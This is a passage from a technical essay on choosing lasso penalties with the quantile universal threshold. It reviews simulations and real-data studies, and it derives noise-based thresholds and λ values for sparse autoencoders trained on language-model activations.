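Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy measured the limits by simulation, using a design from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse vector from few measurements. Each matrix had P = 1,600 columns of independent Gaussian values and between 160 and 1,440 rows. They varied the number of real variables, gave each one a coefficient of ten times the noise level, and assumed that σ was known. They repeated each combination 100 times, which required more than 300,000 lasso fits.

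When few variables were real, the lasso with QUT almost always kept all of them. As the number of real variables grew, the chance of keeping them all dropped abruptly to near zero. The researchers then searched for *any* value of λ that would have kept every real variable, which requires knowing which variables are real. The chance of success dropped at almost the same number of real variables, so QUT was close to the best the lasso could do.

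QUT also selected few unnecessary variables. In the region where it kept all the real variables, its selection was nearly as small as the smallest lasso solution that contained them. Cross-validation also tended to keep the real variables but added many more false ones. BIC did better than cross-validation but worse than QUT.

The signals in this experiment were much stronger than "ten times the noise level" suggests. A column of N standard Gaussian values has a length of about √N, so a coefficient of 10σ is equivalent to about 126σ on an atom of length one when N = 160, and 379σ when N = 1,440. The threshold on that scale is only about 4σ. The experiment therefore tests how much overlap between columns the lasso can handle, and gives little evidence about weak signals. Its widest matrices had ten columns per row, while many SAEs have 16 to 64 atoms per dimension.

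### Weaker signals

Giacobino and colleagues used weaker signals, with N = 100 and P = 1,000. They drew the real coefficients from a Laplace distribution, so that some were close to zero, and rescaled them to reach a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (signal variance divided by noise variance). They compared QUT with a cautious form of cross-validation and with stability selection, which refits the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the variables it selects often. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false discovery rate, averaged over 100 runs.

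| Real variables | Correlation between columns | Signal-to-noise ratio | QUT | Stability selection | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.13 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.79 |

When the variables were uncorrelated, almost every variable QUT selected was real. It found 61% of the real variables when there were two, but only 9% when the same amount of signal was spread over ten. Stability selection did slightly better in all three uncorrelated settings.

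Surprisingly, QUT still found only 20% of the ten variables when the signal was ten times as strong. The likely reason is the estimate of σ. By a rough calculation, a threshold based on the true σ would find about half of them. If the estimate included the whole signal as noise, it would be 3.3 times too high, and the threshold would find about 15%. The square-root lasso, which does not need an estimate of σ, found only 6%.

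Giacobino and colleagues also simulated counts, using Poisson regression. In these simulations, QUT had a false discovery rate between 0.44 and 0.77 even when the columns were uncorrelated, compared with 0.02 to 0.14 for stability selection. This may be because the noise in a count grows with its mean. Real variables raise the mean of some observations, which makes them noisier, whereas the null model gives every observation the same mean.

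### Why correlation causes false discoveries

In the last row of the table, every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.4, and 71% of QUT's selections are false. To see why, write each column as

x_j = √0.4 · u + √0.6 · z_j

where u is common to all 1,000 columns and z_j belongs to column j alone. Every real variable therefore adds some of u to the data.

On the scale of length-one atoms, a typical real coefficient is about 3σ, which is below the threshold of about 4σ. The ten contributions to u partly cancel because the coefficients have random signs, but they typically leave about 6σ. The lasso can detect this, but it has no column for u, so it has to build u from the columns that happen to fit best, and 990 of the 1,000 candidates are false. Even without noise, the projection of the data onto a false column is typically about 4σ, roughly at the threshold. Simulating QUT with the correlated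 columns does not help, because the simulated data are pure noise and contain no signal along u.

Stronger signals do not necessarily solve the problem, because the lasso shrinks the real coefficients and leaves part of the signal unexplained. For the lasso to select exactly the right variables, the matrix has to satisfy the irrepresentable condition. To check it, we regress each absent column on the real columns, multiply each regression coefficient by the sign of that real column's coefficient in the signal, and add up the products. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1 for every absent column.

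The sum is the fraction of the threshold that shrinkage alone uses up. It was 0.31 in the pentagon example. For ten real variables with the same sign and a correlation of 0.4, it is

10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87

Noise of about 0.5σ, the remaining 13% of the threshold, is then enough to bring in a false variable. If the sum is above 1, the lasso cannot select exactly the right variables even without noise. An SAE's dictionary could have the same problem if many of its atoms share a direction.

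Stability selection avoids most of these errors because the columns that stand in for u change from one subsample to the next, so few are selected often enough to keep. But it found only 3% of the ten real variables, or about 0.3 per run, while QUT found 1.3. Much of its low error rate comes from selecting so few variables, since a run that selects none counts as having no false discoveries.

Overlapping columns are not always this harmful. Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy also tested QUT on an astronomy problem, reconstructing a galaxy cluster's brightness at each distance from its centre using a projected image. The 512 columns were wavelets, which are no longer perpendicular after projection, and 54 of them were real. QUT's false discovery rate was 0.11 at all three signal strengths tested, while its true positive rate rose from 0.41 to 0.87. BIC found slightly more real wavelets, but 21% to 29%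 of its selections were false.

### Lasso-Zero

One way to reduce the damage from shrinkage is to fit the data exactly and apply the threshold afterwards. Descloux and Sardy proposed this in *Model selection with lasso-zero*. Their method works as follows:

1. Add N columns of random Gaussian values to the matrix, to give the noise somewhere to go.
2. Among all coefficient vectors that reproduce the data exactly, find the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.
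3. Repeat this with new random columns, 30 times in their tests, and take the median of each original variable's coefficient.
4. Set to zero every median below QUT, which comes from running the same procedure on pure noise.

The coefficients of the random columns also show how large the noise is, so the method does not need a separate estimate of σ.

Descloux and Sardy proved that a version without the random columns can find the right variables under a weaker condition than the lasso needs to find them for every combination of signs. In one of their examples, applying a threshold to the exact fit selected exactly the ten real variables, but the lasso did not do so at any value of λ.

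With 100 observations and 200 or 1,000 independent columns, Lasso-Zero kept its false discovery rate within the 0.05 target even as the number of real variables grew. It did not stay within the target on two correlated matrices, one of gene measurements and one designed for finding jumps in a signal. Its rate was still the lowest of the methods compared, but in the jump problem it found clearly fewer real jumps than the lasso did. Lasso-Zero therefore only partly fixes the failure on correlated data.

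When no column is a linear combination of the others, thresholding the ordinary least squares solution at QUT keeps the chance of any false selection at or below α, however many variables are real. This works because the solution is then unique and a real variable changes only its own coefficient on average. An SAE with more atoms than dimensions cannot meet this condition. Applying Lasso-Zero to an SAE would also require solving about 30 optimisation problems per token.

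### Real data

With real data, nobody knows which variables are relevant, so researchers can only compare how many variables a method selects and how well they predict. Giacobino and colleagues did this for four data sets, splitting each in half at random 100 times. The variables included gene measurements for predicting a type of leukaemia and webpage features for recognising advertisements. QUT predicted well and typically selected more variables than stability selection but fewer than a cautious form of cross-validation.

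QUT has an advantage when data are scarce, because it does not need to hold any back. Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy predicted the octane level of fuel samples from 351 measurements per sample. When they trained on only 10% of the samples, cross-validation performed very badly and QUT predicted better than every other method they tried.

A noise threshold can even give the best predictions. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025), a simulated lasso with 200 dimensions and 300 or 500 observations had its lowest prediction error when the threshold reached the edge of the noise. With 3,000 observations, the noise was negligible and smaller penalties did better.

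Different methods can also select different numbers of variables from the same data. One data set records the activity of 4,088 genes in 71 samples of bacteria that produce riboflavin (vitamin B2). Ma, Sardy and colleagues (2022), in *A phase transition for finding needles in nonlinear haystacks*, report that the lasso with cross-validation selected 30 genes, while Lasso-Zero selected two, both among the 30. A neural network with a QUT penalty had nine nonzero input weights, including weights on those two genes. This agreement is weak evidence that the two genes matter, because all three methods use an L1 penalty on the same data.

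### Supervised neural networks

*What needles do sparse neural networks find in nonlinear haystacks* (Sardy, Hengartner and colleagues, 2020) extended the universal threshold to neural networks that learn to predict a known label from many inputs. The aim is to find which inputs matter. The penalty applies to the weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer. If all the weights from an input are zero, the network ignores that input.

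A neural network's loss is not convex, so it is hard to guarantee that setting these weights to zero gives the lowest possible loss. The method only requires zero to be a *local* minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. By the same argument as for the lasso, this holds if λ is larger than the largest absolute entry of the prediction error's gradient at zero.

The gradient also depends on the later layers, so Ma and colleagues fixed the size of those layers' weights and used the worst case. For one hidden layer, an activation function with slope 1 at zero, and the square root of the squared error as the loss, this gives

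λ₀ = max_j |x_jᵀ(y − ȳ)| / ‖y − ȳ‖

where x_j holds the values of input j, y holds the labels, and ȳ is their average. This is the square-root lasso's formula after subtracting the average label. Extra layers multiply it by a constant. QUT then follows by simulation as before, with pure noise in place of the labels.

A local minimum at zero is only useful if training reaches it. Ma and colleagues raised λ gradually towards QUT to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. They tested this with 500 observations and 50 inputs, where the label was a sum of terms such as 10|x₂ − x₁| plus noise. When no input affected the label, the false discovery rate was close to the intended 0.05, so training usually reached zero. In a linear problem with 100 observations and 200 inputs, the network selected exactly the right inputs almost as often as a square-root lasso with QUT, which had the advantage of assuming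 a linear relationship.

van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma (2025), in *Validation-Free Sparse Learning*, replaced the L1 penalty on each weight θ with

|θ| / (1 + |θ|^0.9)

The new penalty behaves like |θ| near zero, so λ₀ stays the same. For large weights, it grows much more slowly than |θ| and shrinks them less. In linear simulations with 70 observations and 250 variables, the new penalty with QUT selected exactly the right variables more often than the lasso with QUT. Both did so more often than the methods tuned by cross-validation.

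They also tested the method on 14 real classification data sets. The table shows the average number of inputs selected and the accuracy for four of them. LassoNet is another neural network that selects inputs, here tuned by cross-validation. XGBoost combines many decision trees, here with a separate step to select inputs.

| Data set | Inputs available | New penalty with QUT | LassoNet | XGBoost |
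|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean | 16 | 6 (92.3%) | 16 (92.3%) | 13 (92.6%) |
| USPS images | 256 | 18 (88.1%) | 256 (95.1%) | 109 (95.6%) |
| Isolet speech | 617 | 15 (81.3%) | 617 (94.4%) | 98 (92.7%) |
| BASEHOCK text | 4,862 | 14 (84.7%) | 4,248 (95.9%) | 54 (94.8%) |

For the beans, the QUT method dropped ten inputs without losing accuracy. For the text data, XGBoost used 40 more inputs than QUT and was ten percentage points more accurate, which suggests that QUT left out useful inputs. One would expect this if many inputs are relevant but each has a weak effect.

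Ma and colleagues mention sparse autoencoding as a possible use of their method. Their formula does not carry over directly, because their method penalises input weights and simulates noise in the labels, whereas an SAE penalises the activations of its hidden units and has no labels.

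## Computing the penalty for a fixed dictionary

During training, an SAE's atoms and its penalty affect each other, so it is easier to derive a threshold first for a fixed dictionary, such as the decoder of a trained SAE. Coding one token is then a regression on the atoms, and QUT applies with small changes. The thresholds in this section come from calculation, not experiments.

### When every latent is off

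An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so the problem is to find the c ≥ 0 that minimises

½‖x − Dc‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_p)

This is a non-negative lasso. Write u_j for atom j, which has length one. Raising c_j slightly from zero changes the loss at a rate of λ − u_jᵀx, so by the same argument as for the ordinary lasso, every latent is off exactly when λ is at least

λ₀(x) = max_j u_jᵀx

The ordinary lasso has the same condition, but with absolute values. They are not needed here because an atom that points away from the activation cannot get a negative coefficient. This halves the number of ways noise can turn on an atom.

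When some latents are active, a similar condition holds for the residual x − Dc: its projection is exactly λ onto every active atom and at most λ onto every other atom. The lasso therefore compares the threshold with the residual's projection onto each atom, not with the latent's activation. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) states the corresponding condition for the ordinary lasso, which allows negative activations.

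### From noise to a threshold

The procedure adapts the earlier recipe and has five steps:

1. Fix the scale of the activations. Anthropic multiplies them all by one constant so that their average length is √d, while Gao and colleagues rescale each activation to length one.
2. Subtract the decoder's constant vector, if it has one, and rescale every atom to length one. Multiplying a latent's encoder weights and bias by its atom's old length keeps the reconstruction the same.
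3. Choose σ in the same units as the rescaled activations.
4. Simulate pure noise 1,000 times as before, but record the largest projection without taking absolute values. Multiply the 95th percentile (for α = 0.05) by σ, and call the result T.
5. Convert T into a value of λ for the loss in use.

The simulation takes about as much computation as running the encoder on 1,000 tokens. Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because σ has to come from a model of the noise in a network's activations. The first step also affects σ, because rescaling each activation separately divides long activations by larger numbers, which makes the noise level differ between tokens.

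Take d = 768, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, and p = 16,384. The universal threshold is

T = σ√(2 log 16,384) = 4.41σ

If the projections were independent, pure noise would turn on at least one latent 8% of the time, or 16% if coefficients could be negative. Lowering the 8% chance to 5% requires a threshold of 4.52σ.

The projections are not independent because the atoms overlap, but this hardly matters if the atoms point in random directions. The cosine between two of them is then typically only about 1/√768 = 0.036, and the chance of a false selection stays at about 8%. For any dictionary, this chance is at most 8.6%, the sum of the individual chances for the 16,384 atoms. With Gaussian noise of the assumed size, the formula can therefore set the penalty too high, but not much too low.

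Atoms in real dictionaries probably overlap more than atoms in random ones. *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) notes that learned atoms are generally highly correlated, and Anthropic reports that its older training method often produced many nearly identical features. In an extreme case, the 16,384 atoms might be only 1,000 nearly perpendicular directions with about 16 copies of each. The simulated 5% threshold would then be 3.88σ instead of 4.52σ.

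### Converting the threshold into λ

Suppose the loss multiplies the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² by a number a. With an L1 penalty and atoms of length one, a single latent turns on when its projection exceeds λ/(2a), so a threshold of T requires λ = 2aT. If the penalty instead counts active latents, as in a JumpReLU SAE, turning on one latent lowers the error term by a times its squared projection and adds λ to the loss, so the same threshold requires λ = aT². The table gives both values of λ for the example.

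| Error term in the loss | λ for an L1 penalty | λ for an L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squared errors | 4.41σ | 9.70σ² |
| Sum of squared errors | 8.81σ | 19.41σ² |
| Average squared error over the 768 coordinates | 0.0115σ | 0.0253σ² |

The largest value for the L0 penalty is σ² log p, which Giacobino and colleagues also give for choosing the best subset of orthogonal variables. Because this penalty is proportional to σ², rather than to σ as an L1 penalty is, multiplying the activations by 10 requires an L0 penalty 100 times as large.

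Using λ = 8.81σ in code that averages the error over coordinates sets the penalty 768 times too high, which would probably turn off every latent. Averaging both terms over the tokens in a batch doesn't change the required λ. If the code averages the error over the coordinates and the L1 penalty over the latents, λ has to be 16,384 times larger than in the last row, or 188σ.

With an unweighted L1 penalty, the threshold also depends on the atom's length ℓ. It is λ/(2aℓ), because a shorter atom needs a larger coefficient to explain the same part of the activation. Anthropic suggests starting with atoms of length about 0.1, which would have a threshold of 44σ with the sum of squared errors and λ = 8.81σ. Anthropic's loss avoids this by weighting each coefficient by its atom's length, which makes the threshold λ/2 for every atom.

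### One token or a whole corpus

A 5% chance of a false selection applies to one token, but SAEs process millions. To control false selections over n tokens, replace p with np, since there are now np projections that noise could push over the threshold. For a million tokens, this gives

T = σ√(2 log(1,000,000 × 16,384)) = 6.86σ

or λ = 13.72σ with the sum of squared errors. The table compares this with less strict choices. The last column is the chance of detecting a feature with a true strength of 5σ on a given token, if no other feature interferes.

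| Aim | Threshold | False activations per million tokens of noise | Chance of detecting a 5σ feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false latent per token on average | 3.84σ | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Universal threshold for one token | 4.41σ | 86,000 | 72% |
| 5% chance of any false latent per token | 4.52σ | 51,000 | 69% |
| Universal threshold for a million tokens | 6.86σ | 0.06 | 3% |

Controlling false activations across the whole corpus would lose almost every 5σ feature, and it is stricter than most uses of an SAE require. At 4.41σ, noise activates each latent about five times per million tokens. If 50 of the 16,384 latents are active on an average token, the average latent fires about 3,000 times per million tokens, so five false activations make little difference.

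However, five false firings per million tokens is a lot for a latent whose concept appears only once in a million tokens, because the latent would fire on noise about five times as often as on the concept. A researcher could keep the per-token threshold and compare each latent's firing rate with the rate expected from noise, instead of raising the threshold for all latents. Firing at least once is no evidence that a latent is real, because at 4.41σ more than 99% of latents would do so on a million tokens of pure noise.

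### What the encoder does differently

An SAE's one-pass encoder does not solve the lasso, but on pure noise the two methods can agree exactly. Suppose the encoder's weights are the atoms themselves, as they are at the start of training in both Anthropic's and Gao and colleagues' methods, and every latent has a bias of −T. The encoder then returns

c_j = max(u_jᵀx − T, 0)

The encoder sets every latent to zero exactly when the largest projection is at most T. The lasso with threshold T sets them all to zero under the same condition, so a threshold simulated for the lasso gives this encoder the same error rate on noise.

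The two methods separate once the activation contains features. Suppose that 50 features are active, each with strength 10σ, and that all 16,384 atoms point in random directions. Each feature projects slightly onto every absent atom. Together, the 50 projections have a standard deviation of

10σ × √(50/768) = 2.55σ

Adding the noise gives a standard deviation of 2.74σ, so the threshold of 4.41σ is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero. The encoder would turn on roughly 880 latents whose features are absent from the input.

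At the same threshold, the lasso would turn on about 26 false latents, according to a standard approximation for large random dictionaries. As in the earlier example with two atoms, only the part of each feature that shrinkage leaves in the residual interferes. But 26 false latents alongside 50 real ones still make up about a third of the selection, although the threshold was set to allow almost none. This happens because QUT provides only weak control of false positives.

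Raising the bias would not solve the problem in this example. Restoring a margin of 4.41 standard deviations would take a threshold of 12.1σ, which is higher than the features' strength, and fewer than a quarter of them would pass it. Trained SAEs usually have far fewer than 880 active latents, so training must reduce the problem. It could do this by moving the encoder's weights away from the atoms so that the weights cancel some of the interference, or by finding atoms that overlap less when their features occur together.

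For a trained SAE, λ is thus only indirectly connected to the threshold that a latent applies. The JumpReLU recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has an encoder bias, a learned cutoff for each latent, and penalty weights, all as separate quantities. Only the first two act when the SAE runs. One can still calculate where they put the threshold. Let w_j be the encoder weights of latent j, b_j its bias, θ_j its cutoff (zero for a ReLU SAE), and m the decoder's constant vector. If an activation consists of m plus noise, the latent turns on when the noise in its input exceeds

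t_j = (θ_j − b_j − w_jᵀm) / (σ‖w_j‖)

standard deviations. (If the encoder subtracts m first, the term w_jᵀm drops out.) Adding up the Gaussian tail probabilities beyond t_j gives the expected number of latents that noise turns on per token. This requires only the SAE's weights and a value for σ, so researchers could check existing SAEs without retraining them.

The training settings depend on the type of SAE. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to its software library, lists an L1 coefficient for standard and gated SAEs, an L0 coefficient and a starting cutoff for JumpReLU SAEs, and k for TopK SAEs. T could serve as the starting cutoff for a JumpReLU SAE, although training would change it.

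A TopK SAE has no λ to calculate, and its cutoff changes from token to token. With k = 32 in the example, the 32nd largest of 16,384 noise values is about 2.9σ, so on pure noise the cutoff is far below 4.41σ. One could also require each active latent to exceed T, which would make k an upper limit on the number of active latents.

### Shrinkage and refitting

The threshold also determines how much the lasso underestimates the features it keeps. Let S be the set of active latents and D_S the matrix of their atoms. The conditions in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* give their coefficients as

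c_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λ1)

where 1 is a vector of ones. Without λ, this would be the ordinary least squares fit on the active atoms. The penalty therefore subtracts λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹1. If the atoms are perpendicular, every coefficient loses λ, but otherwise the loss depends on how they overlap. For two active atoms with a cosine of ρ, each coefficient loses λ/(1 + ρ). At λ = 4.41σ, that is 2.94σ if the cosine is 0.5 and 8.81σ if it is −0.5. Adding the same constant back to every coefficient would not undo this.

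Shrinkage can account for most of the reconstruction error. With 50 strong, perpendicular features in 768 dimensions, the noise that the active atoms cannot fit contributes 718σ² to the squared error, while shrinkage contributes 50 × 19.41σ² = 970σ².

Refitting 50 active latents by least squares means solving 50 equations per token. This removes the bias but adds some variance. With two atoms at a cosine of 0.5, the variance of each coefficient rises from σ² to 1.33σ², an increase that is small compared with the squared bias removed (8.6σ²). If refitting gives a latent a negative coefficient, that latent has to be dropped and the others refitted.

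JumpReLU and TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage without refitting, so their coefficients still contain interference from other features. Anthropic's 2024 recipe kept the L1 penalty and listed shrinkage among its remaining problems. The team thought some training after the main run might help.

### Autoencoders that learn a threshold from noise

A network can also learn a threshold without any penalty if its training data are noisy. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with one ReLU layer of 10,000 units on small colour images. They added independent Gaussian noise to every input, and the loss was only the error in reconstructing the clean image.

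The units learned negative biases, which became more negative in proportion to the noise, up to a cutoff. Fewer units were active for each image as the noise increased. The biases of different units converged to about the same value. Forcing all units to share one bias barely changed reconstruction or sparsity.

The reason resembles the argument for the universal threshold. Noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate becomes noise of standard deviation σ‖w‖ in a unit with weights w. If the unit's input is normally far below zero, the ReLU blocks nearly all of this noise. Larger weights do not help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. The unit therefore needs a negative bias and weights that respond strongly to a few specific patterns.

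The effect also appeared in a small GPT-2 model when the researchers added noise before each of its three feedforward layers and removed it later in training. With σ = 3, 2% of the units in the second layer were active, compared with 18% in a model trained without noise, and performance was not significantly worse. Noise did not always lead to sparsity. On compressed versions of the images, plain gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches could find a solution in which about half the units stayed active and the biases did not change.

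These results support the idea that a ReLU encoder's bias can act as a noise threshold. They don't suggest that ordinary SAE training finds the universal threshold, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, including any noise, and only the penalty pushes it to remove that noise. Even with clean targets, training minimises reconstruction error, and the soft threshold with the lowest error can be far below the universal one, as in the earlier example with 1,024 coefficients.

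### Comparison with penalties in use

Dictionary learning for images has its own rule of thumb. Mairal, Bach and colleagues cut photographs into small patches of m numbers each, rescaled every patch to length one, and set

λ = 1.2/√m

in the loss with the factor ½. A typical coordinate of a vector of length one is 1/√m, so the threshold is 1.2 times a typical coordinate. The researchers call 1/√m a classical normalisation factor, but they chose 1.2 because it gave a reasonable number of nonzero coefficients. In a later paper, Mairal and colleagues recommend values around 0.15 for patches, which equals 1.2/√64 for patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and suggest trying seven values from 0.075 to 0.225.

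The universal threshold for the smallest patches, with 256 atoms, is 3.33σ. If a patch were only noise, σ would be the size of a typical coordinate, and a threshold of 1.2σ would be much too low. But the two rules give the same threshold if σ is 36% of a typical coordinate, which means that noise makes up 13% of the patch's squared length. The table gives this implied noise share for the three sets of patches and for Anthropic's default of λ = 5, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.5 typical coordinates. The numbers of active coefficients for the patches come from *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*.

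| Data | Atoms | Threshold, in typical coordinates | Active coefficients | Implied noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patches, 64 numbers | 256 | 1.2 | about 10 | 13% |
| Colour patches, 432 numbers | 512 | 1.2 | about 40 | 12% |
| Grey patches, 256 numbers | 1,024 | 1.2 | about 40 | 10% |
| Language model activations, λ = 5 | 131,072 | 2.5 | 33 to 70 | 27% |

The same constant gave about 10 active coefficients on one set of patches and 40 on the others. Mairal, Bach and colleagues say there is no analytic link between λ and the number of nonzero coefficients. A noise threshold does not provide one either, because it can be used to predict how many coefficients are active on pure noise, but not on data with features.

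On the same scale, Anthropic's default is about twice as high as the rule for image patches. It also seems higher than noise alone would justify. In Anthropic's tests with λ = 5, the SAEs left 7% to 16% of the activations unexplained, depending on the site. If all of this were noise, the universal threshold would correspond to a λ between 2.5 and 3.9. This check is rough, because the unexplained part also includes missed features and shrinkage, and the SAE may have fitted some of the noise. The extra penalty could be useful if it helps the encoder suppress interference, which a threshold based on noise alone doesn't account for.

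## What changes when the dictionary is learned from the data

The thresholds calculated so far assume that the noise has no influence on the atoms. SAE training breaks this assumption because it moves the atoms to lower the loss, and on pure noise this moves them towards the noise. Simulating QUT with a fixed dictionary misses this effect. The calculations below show how large the effect is for a million tokens, again with d = 768 and 16,384 atoms. The loss includes the factor ½, so λ is the threshold.

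### When atoms can point anywhere

Suppose training can choose both the atoms, all of length one, and the non-negative coefficients. Take one activation x with coefficients c, and let s be their sum. The reconstruction Dc adds up vectors whose lengths total s, so it is no longer than s, and its inner product with x is at most s‖x‖. Compared with setting every coefficient to zero, the loss for this activation changes by

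½‖Dc‖² − xᵀDc + λs ≥ (λ − ‖x‖)s

If λ is at least ‖x‖, the change is never negative, so zero is the best code for x under any dictionary. If λ is smaller than ‖x‖, an atom pointing along x with a coefficient of ‖x‖ − λ lowers the loss by ½(‖x‖ − λ)². The other activations can leave that atom off. All-zero coding is therefore the global optimum, the best solution over all dictionaries and coefficients, exactly when

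λ ≥ max_i ‖x_i‖

The formula doesn't depend on the number of atoms, because one free atom is enough to break the condition. A ReLU encoder doesn't change the result, because a single latent with suitable weights and bias can turn on for the longest activation alone. That activation projects further onto its own direction than any other activation does.

When the atoms are learned, the length of the whole vector thus replaces the largest projection, which Giacobino and colleagues use for a fixed matrix. Dorrell (2026) derives a more general condition in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. A local optimum of the dictionary and codes is also a global optimum if no activation has a residual longer than λ. When every latent is off, each residual is the activation minus the decoder's constant vector, so the condition becomes the one above.

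The two thresholds are far apart on Gaussian noise. With a fixed random dictionary, the largest of the 16 billion projections in a million tokens is about 6.9σ, as calculated earlier. The length of a noise vector combines the noise in all 768 coordinates, so it is typically √768 σ = 27.7σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. The longest of a million such vectors is about five standard deviations above the average, at 31σ. A random atom captures on average 1/768 of a noise vector's squared length, while an atom pointing in the vector's direction captures all of it.

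### Between 7σ and 31σ

Between the two thresholds, all-zero coding with a random dictionary is a local minimum but not a global one. At λ = 10σ, the chance that any of the 16 billion projections exceeds the threshold is about one in eight trillion, so every latent is off. Turning the atoms slightly does not lower the loss, because their projections remain well below 10σ. An atom aimed directly at a typical noise vector would lower the loss by ½(27.7 − 10)²σ² = 157σ², but it would first have to turn through directions that leave the loss unchanged.

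Gradient descent cannot leave such a point, because latents that are off on every token get no gradient, but SAE training does not normally start there. If the encoder weights equal the atoms and the biases are zero, about half the latents are on at the start, and the penalty then pushes them down. Whether they all turn off or some come to respond to particular tokens depends on the path training takes, which neither threshold describes.

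van Cutsem and colleagues require zero to be only a local minimum, but for any values of the unpenalised weights, which in an SAE include the decoder. All-zero coding would therefore have to be a local minimum for *every* dictionary, including one with an atom aimed at the longest activation. This leads back to 31σ, so switching from global to local minima lowers the threshold only if something also restricts the dictionary.

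### What learned atoms do with noise

A threshold of 31σ would exclude noise but also real features. Suppose noise makes up 10% of an activation's squared length, and 50 equally strong, perpendicular features make up the rest. Each feature then has a strength of 11.8σ, which is far above the per-token threshold of 4.41σ for a fixed dictionary but far below 31σ.

The high threshold comes from treating any nonzero coefficient as a failure, even if one atom fires on one token in a million. It is more informative to ask how much an atom can gain from noise. At λ = 4.41σ, an atom that memorises one typical noise vector lowers the loss by

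½(27.7 − 4.41)²σ² = 271σ²

An atom shared equally by m perpendicular noise vectors lowers the objective by a total of only ½(27.7 − 4.41√m)²σ². For two vectors this is 230σ², less than the 271σ² from an atom aligned with just one, so noise favors atoms that each fit a single token.

Real features have an advantage over memorised noise because they recur. An atom on a feature of strength 10σ lowers the loss by about 16σ² each time the feature appears, so after about 17 appearances it has lowered the loss more than an atom that memorises one token. For a feature of strength 5σ, the gain per appearance is only 0.6σ², so this takes about 460 appearances. In a million tokens, an atom therefore lowers the loss more by learning a real feature than by memorising noise, if the feature is common or strong enough. But once every such feature has an atom, spare atoms can still lower the loss by memorising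 noise.

The effect on the total loss depends on the number of tokens per latent. If each of 16,384 atoms memorises one of a million noise vectors, the total loss falls by about 1%. With only four tokens per atom, it would fall by about 18%. The spatial-reasoning SAEs described earlier had fewer than four tokens per latent, so their good reconstruction could be partly due to memorisation. With unlimited data, memorising does not lower the average loss, and if the noise is equally strong in every direction, all atoms are equally useful. The threshold for a global optimum still rises slowly as data are added, reaching about 32σ for a billion tokens.

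A fixed-dictionary QUT can still be used after training if it is applied only to tokens that were not used to learn the dictionary. Fresh noise is independent of the atoms, so the earlier simulation gives the right error rate. The threshold controls how often a latent fires on noise, but it does not show whether the latent's atom corresponds to a feature. A memorised atom has a projection of 27.7σ on its own training token, more than six times the threshold, and so looks like a very strong feature. It would fire about five times on a million fresh noise tokens, as often as a random atom. A much higher firing rate on held-out text would rule out pure memorisation, although interference from other features could also produce it.

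### A theorem with a lower and an upper limit on λ

A separate line of theory asks when dictionary learning can find the true atoms. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, studied the L1 loss with noisy data and more atoms than dimensions. They assume that each activation is

x = D°α + ε

where D° is the true dictionary, ε is noise and α has k nonzero coefficients. Every set of k atoms is equally likely. The noise has the same variance in every direction, and its length never exceeds a bound M. The nonzero coefficients are never smaller in size than a positive number a.

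Their theorem says that, with unlimited data, the average loss has a local minimum close to D° if the atoms overlap little enough and λ lies in a certain window. When the atoms are perpendicular, the window is simply

M < λ ≤ a/4

The upper limit keeps the penalty from shrinking true coefficients too close to zero. The lower limit prevents the noise from turning on an absent atom, whatever its direction, because no projection of the noise is longer than the noise itself. This is the same worst case as in the calculation for learned atoms. Gaussian noise has no strict bound, but taking M from the longest of a million noise vectors gives about 31σ. The smallest true coefficient would then have to be at least 125σ.

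Overlap narrows the window. The general lower limit is

λ > M · E|α| / (3.5 · A · (C_max − C_min))

where E|α| is the average size of a nonzero coefficient and A is the greatest possible length of the vector α. C_min is zero for perpendicular atoms and grows with their overlap, while C_max shrinks with it. The window closes when the two meet. If the atoms overlap, the theorem also allows the minimum to lie some distance from D°, and this distance grows in proportion to λ. Without noise there is no lower limit, so λ can be made as small as desired and the minimum approaches the true dictionary.

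The table shows whether the theorem's assumptions hold for an SAE with d = 768 and p = 16,384. The cumulative coherence is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and k others.

| Assumption | At the size of this SAE |
|---|---|
| Cumulative coherence is at most 1/4 | k ≤ 7 for the best possible dictionary, k = 1 for a random one |
| k ≤ p / (16(‖D°‖ + 1)²), where ‖D°‖ is the largest singular value | k ≤ 32 at best |
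| C_min is below C_max | Fails for every k |
| Signs of different coefficients are uncorrelated | Fails, because SAE coefficients are never negative |
| All sets of k atoms are equally likely | Fails if some features are more common than others or tend to occur together |
| Number of samples is of order dp³ | 3 × 10¹⁵ before constants |

The third row excludes every dictionary of this size. For C_min to be below C_max, a quantity that is at least 16.6k would have to be smaller than one that is at most 1. At the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, even k = 1 would require d to exceed about 210,000. Gribonval and colleagues say that the theorem needs p to be at most of order d², and mention 256 atoms for patches of 64 pixels as a practical case within that range, but that case also fails with the theorem's actual constants. They suspect that the limit on p arises because their proof uses coherence,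 and that it is not a real limit on dictionary learning.

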